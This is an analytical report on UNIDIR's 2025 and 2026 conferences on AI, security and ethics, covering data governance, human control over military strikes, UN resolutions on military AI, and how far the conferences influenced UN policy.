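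Those records also have to be kept after the system is retired. Alexi Drew of the Red Cross shared the concern in the 2024 brief that retirement is neglected, and added that organisations do not agree on the stages of a system's life. A retired system may contain sensitive training data and logs of past attacks. People who relied on it need to know when it is no longer available and why. Wiping everything would keep this information secret, but accountability requires keeping evidence that a court may want years later. Knight Capital shows how an incomplete retirement can go wrong. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.

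### Data

Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute thought governance discussions start too late, once the system is finished. He would ask earlier where the data came from, how people processed it, which laws apply to it, and with whom its owner may share it. Data reflects someone's choices about what to collect and how to label it, so it is not a neutral record. If analysts labelled every man near a checkpoint as a fighter, a program trained on that data could reproduce the labels perfectly and still misidentify civilians as fighters.

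Kazuo Noguchi of Hitachi America divided the life of data into 11 stages, from collection to adjustment or deletion, with checks at each. The same drone footage falls under different legal rules in peacetime and in war. Existing frameworks have not systematically addressed whether armed forces may use in war the data they collected about civilians in peacetime. Liu noted that federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place, began as a way to protect privacy. Frontline units now use it to train AI without revealing where they are.

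Paree Zarolia of Google discussed labels on AI-generated content. Google's research found that about one in seven users assume unlabelled content is unmodified, so labelling some fakes can make unlabelled ones more believable. The finding does not show that labels do more harm than good. But an enemy has no reason to label its forgeries, so an intelligence service cannot treat a missing label as a sign that an image is genuine. Invisible watermarks have the same weakness until nearly every developer uses them.

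### Human control

Guterres had told the conference that humans must always keep control over decisions. Yasmin Afina, speaking on the panel about the human element, referred to the argument that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) contains "no specific and precise obligation" for a human element, in treaties or in custom. People commit many violations, so adding a person does not always make an attack more lawful. States and individuals remain responsible for choosing to buy and use a system. On this view, the useful question is what human involvement contributes to compliance.

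The two positions are compatible, since Guterres was saying what states should do and Afina was describing what the law expressly requires. Although the law sets no specific duty, Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and many lawyers infer from this that a person must be able to make that judgment.

Jovana Davidovic of PRIO disagreed with Guterres more directly. She argued that ethics requires an appropriate human intention behind the use of force, but that this does not have to mean "having a human as the final presser of the button". She proposed that any rule on human involvement specify its purpose, the type of involvement it requires, and the stage of targeting at which that involvement is required.

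The simple rule that a human must approve each strike shows why the questions are useful. Under this rule, an officer might see a target that an AI system has selected, with a confidence score, and have 20 seconds to press "approve".

Davidovic listed safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions as possible purposes of human control. If the aim is to have someone to hold responsible, the officer's name in a log may be enough, though it would be unfair to blame a person who had no real chance to notice the mistake. If the aim is safety, the officer needs the original images and enough time to find errors. If the aim is dignity, someone must consider the person who may die, and looking at a score for 20 seconds is hardly enough. Because the rule has no stated purpose, an army can comply in whatever way takes the least effort.

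Approval could mean control, where the officer can stop the strike, judgment about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, or deliberation with a lawyer and other staff. Davidovic's fourth type is intent, where the system's actions stay within what the commander wanted. A commander might achieve this by setting tight limits on place, time and target in advance, but would still break the rule by not approving each strike.

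The targeting cycle starts with the commander's aims, followed by developing and validating targets, choosing a weapon, attacking and assessing the damage. The rule seems to apply just before the attack. By then, a program may have classified people as targets, and the officer sees only those it selected. The rule doesn't define "each strike", which could mean one missile or a swarm of 50 drones. It also doesn't require anyone to check again if a school bus arrives after approval.

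A better rule might require an officer with legal training to examine the original images before the weapon is released, judge whether the attack is lawful, and cancel it if the situation changes while cancelling is still possible. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at training records, screen designs and how long officers take. The rule would also prohibit ship defences against incoming missiles, because there is no time for such a review, so states would need a separate rule for those.

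Davidovic's three questions make a rule testable, but a government could answer them all precisely and still permit machines to select and attack people with little supervision. She also observed that the choice of words is partly political. "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" may describe some operations better than "meaningful human control", and states that want few limits can accept it more easily. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that specific requirements should take priority over agreement on terms, which the 2024 brief had already described as out of reach. Paolo Benanti of the Pontifical Gregorian University argued that the debate about lethal autonomy should come before deployment, because deploying a technology redistributes power and narrows later choices.

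### Uses beyond weapons, and states that buy AI

Drew pointed out that AI is more commonly used for purposes the CCW talks leave out, such as logistics and training, than in autonomous weapons. Avishan Bodjnoud of the UN's peace operations department described one such use, a language model for the records of 71 peacekeeping missions. The lessons of nearly eight decades are scattered across reports and debriefings, and soldiers who need them often have little time or internet access. The model is meant to find and explain past experience, with a human always making the decision.

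Bodjnoud ruled out using it for real-time decisions because a model's training data stops at a certain date. That reason is weaker now that language models can search current documents before they answer. A peacekeeping model could search the morning's reports, for example. Better reasons for caution are that a model can misstate what it finds and that old mission reports reflect their writers' biases. The project considered adding synthetic data to correct such biases, but that only works if its designers know what is missing.

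Yhasmin Mendes de Moura of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization presented a platform that combines 26 indicators of climate, security and economic conditions and drafts reports on fragile regions. Its code and data are public, so anyone can check how it reached a result. Armed forces will rarely publish the code and data for their own systems, and a foreign buyer may get no more access than the public.

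For many governments, the main difficulty is checking a developer's claim that a system is reliable. If they cannot check it, their rules on reliability have little effect. Jason Dass, of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general's office, said that small states mostly buy security AI and so depend on choices made by suppliers abroad. Their courts may have to decide whether to admit a facial recognition match as evidence, a question that rules for military operations do not cover. David Sully of Advai said that many courses teach people to build AI but few teach them to make it fail, which is what a tester must do. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation called for independent testing capacity in defence ministries and regulators.

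But training would not be enough. Francisco Rodríguez of FLACSO Ecuador, a graduate school and research institute, found that armed forces and companies in Latin America want to develop systems for their own needs, such as monitoring ecosystems by drone and managing borders, and do not see themselves as catching up with richer countries. Confidentiality terms in many development and purchase contracts, however, stop independent researchers from learning what the systems do or how they might fail. Governments could negotiate a right to outside testing before they sign, and small states would have more leverage if they negotiated together.

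## The second conference, June 2026, and its connection to UN debates

UNIDIR held the second conference (AISE26) in Geneva on 18–19 June 2026, in the hall where governments had spent the previous three days discussing military AI beyond autonomous weapons. When AISE25 met in March 2025, the General Assembly had passed one resolution on the subject and had not yet held a meeting on it. By June 2026, governments had also sent the UN their views and voted on a second resolution.

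### Two resolutions and three days of talks

In resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, the General Assembly asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups for their views on military AI in "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as command and control, intelligence, logistics and training. States could also propose a format for future talks. Afina and Mannsperger list possible models, including a group of government experts, a working group open to every state and an independent scientific panel. The deadline for submissions was 11 April 2025, two weeks after AISE25.

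Guterres published the resulting report, A/80/78, on 5 June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes it as the first report by a Secretary-General on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea then introduced a follow-up resolution in the First Committee, according to a United Nations transcript. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5.

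The United States had voted for the 2024 text but opposed this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Its delegation argued that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The objection was strong given that the resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting. Many states that were willing to talk would not accept a specific demand. Support fell to 118, with 9 against and 44 abstentions, when the Assembly voted on a text requiring human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations.

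The meeting, which the UN calls "informal exchanges", took place on 15–17 June 2026. The agenda in *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, began with a review of A/80/78 and a recorded message from Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the office. Companies, academics and civil society groups could take part alongside states. The United States did not attend.

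*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the fullest account. Speakers discussed programs that recommend a course of action to a commander, and targeting software such as the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment, leading to errors that killed civilians or escalation that neither side wanted. Many speakers insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

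Participants did not agree on a remedy. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative rejected any binding measures. Most participants thought more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to work out what the General Assembly should do next.

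According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". He also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. Privacy International, a London campaign group, argued in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that human rights law already binds states throughout an AI system's life, in war as well as peace.

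Resolution 80/58 required UNODA only to give the First Committee a factual summary of the talks, which were not meant to produce an agreed text. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, nevertheless think the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum that brings the scattered initiatives together. They hope for this outcome but expect it to be difficult, because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to write rules jointly. The American delegation had feared a similar outcome.

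It is unclear what the First Committee decided in autumn 2026 about a follow-up to resolution 80/58. Two votes on related subjects could be mistaken for that decision. A General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 25 November the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

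### The programme of AISE26

UNIDIR prepared for the conference with a webinar series, "Road to AISE26", and an inter-faith meeting on 12 June. Digital Watch's *Inter-faith dialogue on artificial intelligence, security and ethics* (2026) said the meeting would include Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and Sikh perspectives on subjects such as human dignity and accountability.

The 2026 conference had four themes, down from six in 2025. The first day covered "Technology 101" and "Applications and integration", and the second covered "Stakeholder perspectives" and "Reflections for the present and the future". The UNIDIR agenda includes 16 lightning talks of about five minutes each and three longer conversations with senior officials: Nakamitsu (20 minutes), Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo (30 minutes), and Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (40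 minutes). Grossi's agency inspects nuclear sites, and people who want an international inspectorate for AI often take it as their model. Several speakers at AISE25 had doubted that the model would work for AI.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had changed quickly since the first conference but received only fifteen minutes, in three consecutive lightning talks. Asim Khwaja, a British civil servant speaking in a personal capacity, covered their use in cyber defence, and the security researcher Yagmur Ceren Atay covered their value to attackers. Ulysse Richard of UNODA spoke about decision support that "remembers, reprioritizes and reaches". Such agents pose a problem for any rule that an officer must approve a machine's output. The rule depends on a fixed moment of decision, but an agent that keeps its own notes and reorders its own tasks may have settled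 most of the question before the officer sees it.

**Companies and investors** had more time. In a 50-minute panel, speakers from the Heartland Initiative, AWO and Simplex Heritage discussed what investors can do. Another panel, "The responsibility chain", brought together Helsing (a German maker of military AI), the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg, Microsoft, Udu Technologies and the UN human rights office (OHCHR). RAISE's public member list includes no large arms manufacturers. Palantir, the maker of Maven, gave a half-hour demonstration called "Building blocks for AI Governance". Advai, a sponsor of the 2025 conference, had half an hour for its Model Arena, which it presented as a new way for armed forces to evaluate and buy AI. Both companies know the subject well, but they were also presenting to possible customers.

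Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute and Nathan Heath of Syntony discussed **deepfakes of prisoners of war**. The Third Geneva Convention obliges a captor to protect prisoners from insults and "public curiosity", which limits the use of real footage as propaganda. It is uncertain how far this rule, which concerns the treatment of prisoners, covers fabricated footage. A captor could fake a video of a real prisoner saying things he never said, or show a man alive who has died, and his family would have no way to check.

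The session on **norms between the United States and China** reunited two sides of an existing unofficial dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who in 2025 had described the dialogue's trouble with terminology, appeared with David Edelman of MIT and Brookings and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation.

### The diplomats, the absentees and the audience

The conference closed with two panels of diplomats. Denis Zhuikov of Russia, Claudio Leopoldino of Brazil and Mahmoud ElNasharty of Egypt discussed how the layers of governance fit together. Anne Lazar-Sury of France, Song Si-jin of South Korea and Shen Jian of China discussed the roles of companies and other groups.

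No written account of the speakers' arguments seems to have been published. The full video is on YouTube, but UNIDIR's article about AISE26 describes only the conference's formats and aims. The reports on AISE25 took more than 14 months, so at the same pace a summary of AISE26 would come out in the second half of 2027. Until then, the main written record is the agenda, which lists who was due to speak and on what subject.

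Russia had voted against resolution 80/58 and opposed binding measures at the exchanges earlier that week, yet it put forward a serving diplomat for AISE26. In 2025, the only Russian speaker was an academic. The change gives some support to UNIDIR's claim that it can keep rivals talking. The claim is weaker for the United States, which again had no official listed on the agenda and had also missed the exchanges.

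Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was on the agenda either, nor was anyone from Google, which had sent a speaker in 2025. Developers of the most capable models know things about agents and their failures that few outsiders can learn, so a discussion of military agents without them has to rely on published material. The agenda also listed no one from the International Committee of the Red Cross or Stop Killer Robots.

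In 2026 the conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide", according to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics*. UNIDIR does not define "reached" or explain how it counted, but in publicity the word usually covers everyone who may have seen a post or an advertisement, not only those who attended. The total is about 50 times the 6,500 people whom UNIDIR counted in Geneva and online in 2025, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. UNIDIR does not seem to have published the number who came to the Palais des Nations or watched the stream in 2026.

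### Which of the 2025 questions came up

At the end of the three Benchmark reports, Afina and Mannsperger set 11 questions for AISE26. At the conference, most of these questions had at least one session on a similar topic.

| Question set for 2026 | Closest session on the agenda |
|---|---|
| What should the UN do, and in what kind of forum? | Closing panel with Russia, Brazil and Egypt |
| Who should take part, and what is industry's role? | Closing panel with France, South Korea and China; "The responsibility chain" |
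| Which measures work across a system's life and technical layers? | Lightning talk on a life cycle model for adversarial testing |
| How much do regional differences matter? | Talks on Kenya, Africa and small island states |
| How reliable must a system be, and who checks? | Deep-dive on assurance for high-stakes systems |
| How can technical tests become purchasing standards? | Deep-dive on Advai's Model Arena |
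| When do separately tested systems become risky in combination? | None |
| What human role do different uses require, including agents? | Richard's lightning talk; deep-dive on human-centred defence AI |
| How should states deal with AI beyond weapons? | Deep-dives on satellite analysis and veterans' mental health |
| What belongs at the global, regional and national levels? | Closing panel with Russia, Brazil and Egypt |
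| What guidance do commanders, buyers and developers need? | IBM Consulting's exercise to collect requirements from participants |

The missing subject, which Arnaud Valli had raised in 2025, is important. Agents make it more pressing because an agent may call on several other programs in an order that no tester tried. A speaker may have mentioned the subject in passing, but no session was devoted to it.

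The conference only partly covered the question about reliability. Several sessions concerned testing methods, but no title mentions how reliable a system must be. Even with a test bought from a company, a government has to decide how many wrongly identified vehicles it will accept, and ministries may not want to state that number in public.

UNIDIR published the reports in June 2026, too late to influence the proposals, because the call for abstracts had closed on 6 April. UNIDIR's staff could still have used the questions when they chose among proposals and invited speakers. It is equally possible that Afina, the contact for the 2026 conference, already knew much of the programme when she and Mannsperger settled on the questions. In that case, the good match in the table is less impressive than it looks.

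### Evidence of influence on the UN

UNIDIR writes that the conference became "a channel for substantive input" into national, regional and multilateral initiatives. It gives no example of a decision that changed as a result, and mentions only that AISE25 took place before the deadline for views under resolution 79/239.

Timing alone is weak evidence. A government's submission usually has to pass through several ministries, so many drafts were probably well advanced by late March 2025, although a delegate could still have added a point heard in Geneva. AISE26 came after the informal exchanges, so it could only have affected what states did in the autumn.

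The evidence of contact between the people involved is stronger. Song spoke at both conferences and proposed the next steps at the exchanges. Nakamitsu opened AISE25, sent a message to the exchanges and was on the programme of AISE26. Richard works for the office that organised the exchanges, and a Dutch foreign ministry official belongs to RAISE. Ideas could easily have passed between the two processes, but these contacts do not show in which direction. The Netherlands and South Korea, which introduced resolution 80/58, help fund the conference's organisers, and the Dutch began the REAIM summits before RAISE existed. The two governments' interests may have shaped the conference at least as much as it shaped their diplomacy.

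Better evidence is a citation in the UN Secretary-General's *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact*, issued on 22 July 2025 as A/80/237. The report calls for a "whole-of-life approach" to governing military AI, which it defines as finding points to intervene from design through use to decommissioning. For this it cites the policy brief that Afina and Persi Paoli wrote from the first roundtable. All four footnotes in the report's section on AI and autonomy are to works that Afina wrote or co-wrote, including *Bytes and Battles*, so the section relies heavily on UNIDIR.

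This shows that RAISE's work reached the UN Secretariat, but not that it changed a government's position. A/80/237 is a general survey of technology, produced under a different resolution from A/80/78, the report on military AI that states discussed at the exchanges. Afina and Mannsperger cite A/80/78 as a sign that UN documents increasingly acknowledge the end of a system's life, which was one of the concerns of the 2024 brief. The brief may have influenced the report, but other people had raised the issue too. It is still unclear whether A/80/78 or any of the submissions behind it credits RAISE or the conference. A state citing either in its own submission would be better evidence of influence than a footnote by UN staff.

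The strongest evidence of RAISE's influence would be a distinctive phrase or proposal that began there and later appeared in a text that states adopted. Other phrases can be traced in this way. In 2019 the CCW expert group adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which holds that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and applies this across a weapon's entire life cycle. Seven years later Ambassador Singh used the same words about military AI in general. No phrase from RAISE has a comparable history so far. As the 2019 principle shows, the life cycle idea was in UN documents long before the Bellagio meeting, so its appearance in a later text would be weak evidence of RAISE's influence.

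Resolution 80/58 opened the exchanges to industry and researchers, as RAISE's members would have wanted, but the General Assembly would not have needed to get the idea from RAISE. Resolution 79/239 had already asked the same groups for their views, and the REAIM summits had included them since 2023.

### The industry framework

The most likely practical product is a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, which UNIDIR is developing with OHCHR. These voluntary guidelines are meant to translate existing international law and norms into measures companies can carry out. UNIDIR leads the project and is consulting companies and governments.

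The idea fits closely with what OHCHR's Tim Engelhardt and Isabel Ebert told AISE25 about the responsibilities of states and companies for data. They recommended that organisations collect only the data they need for their purpose, check regularly for harm to human rights and give victims a way to obtain a remedy. Afina and Mannsperger connect this to the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply to companies in every sector. Under this approach, a maker of targeting software would have to consider how a buyer is likely to use the product as well as whether it works on delivery. At AISE26, Wafa Ben Hassine of OHCHR was on the same panel as representatives of Helsing, Kongsberg and Microsoft, the kinds of company the framework is meant for.

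However, neither UNIDIR nor Afina and Mannsperger credit RAISE or the conference with the framework. Afina and Mannsperger list its launch among the milestones between AISE25 and AISE26, alongside A/80/78 and resolution 80/58, and UNIDIR describes the framework as one of several projects in its wider work on AI. OHCHR also had its own reasons to take part, since its B-Tech project applies the same Guiding Principles to technology companies. The conference probably helped the two UN bodies meet companies and try out their arguments, but they might well have written the framework without it.
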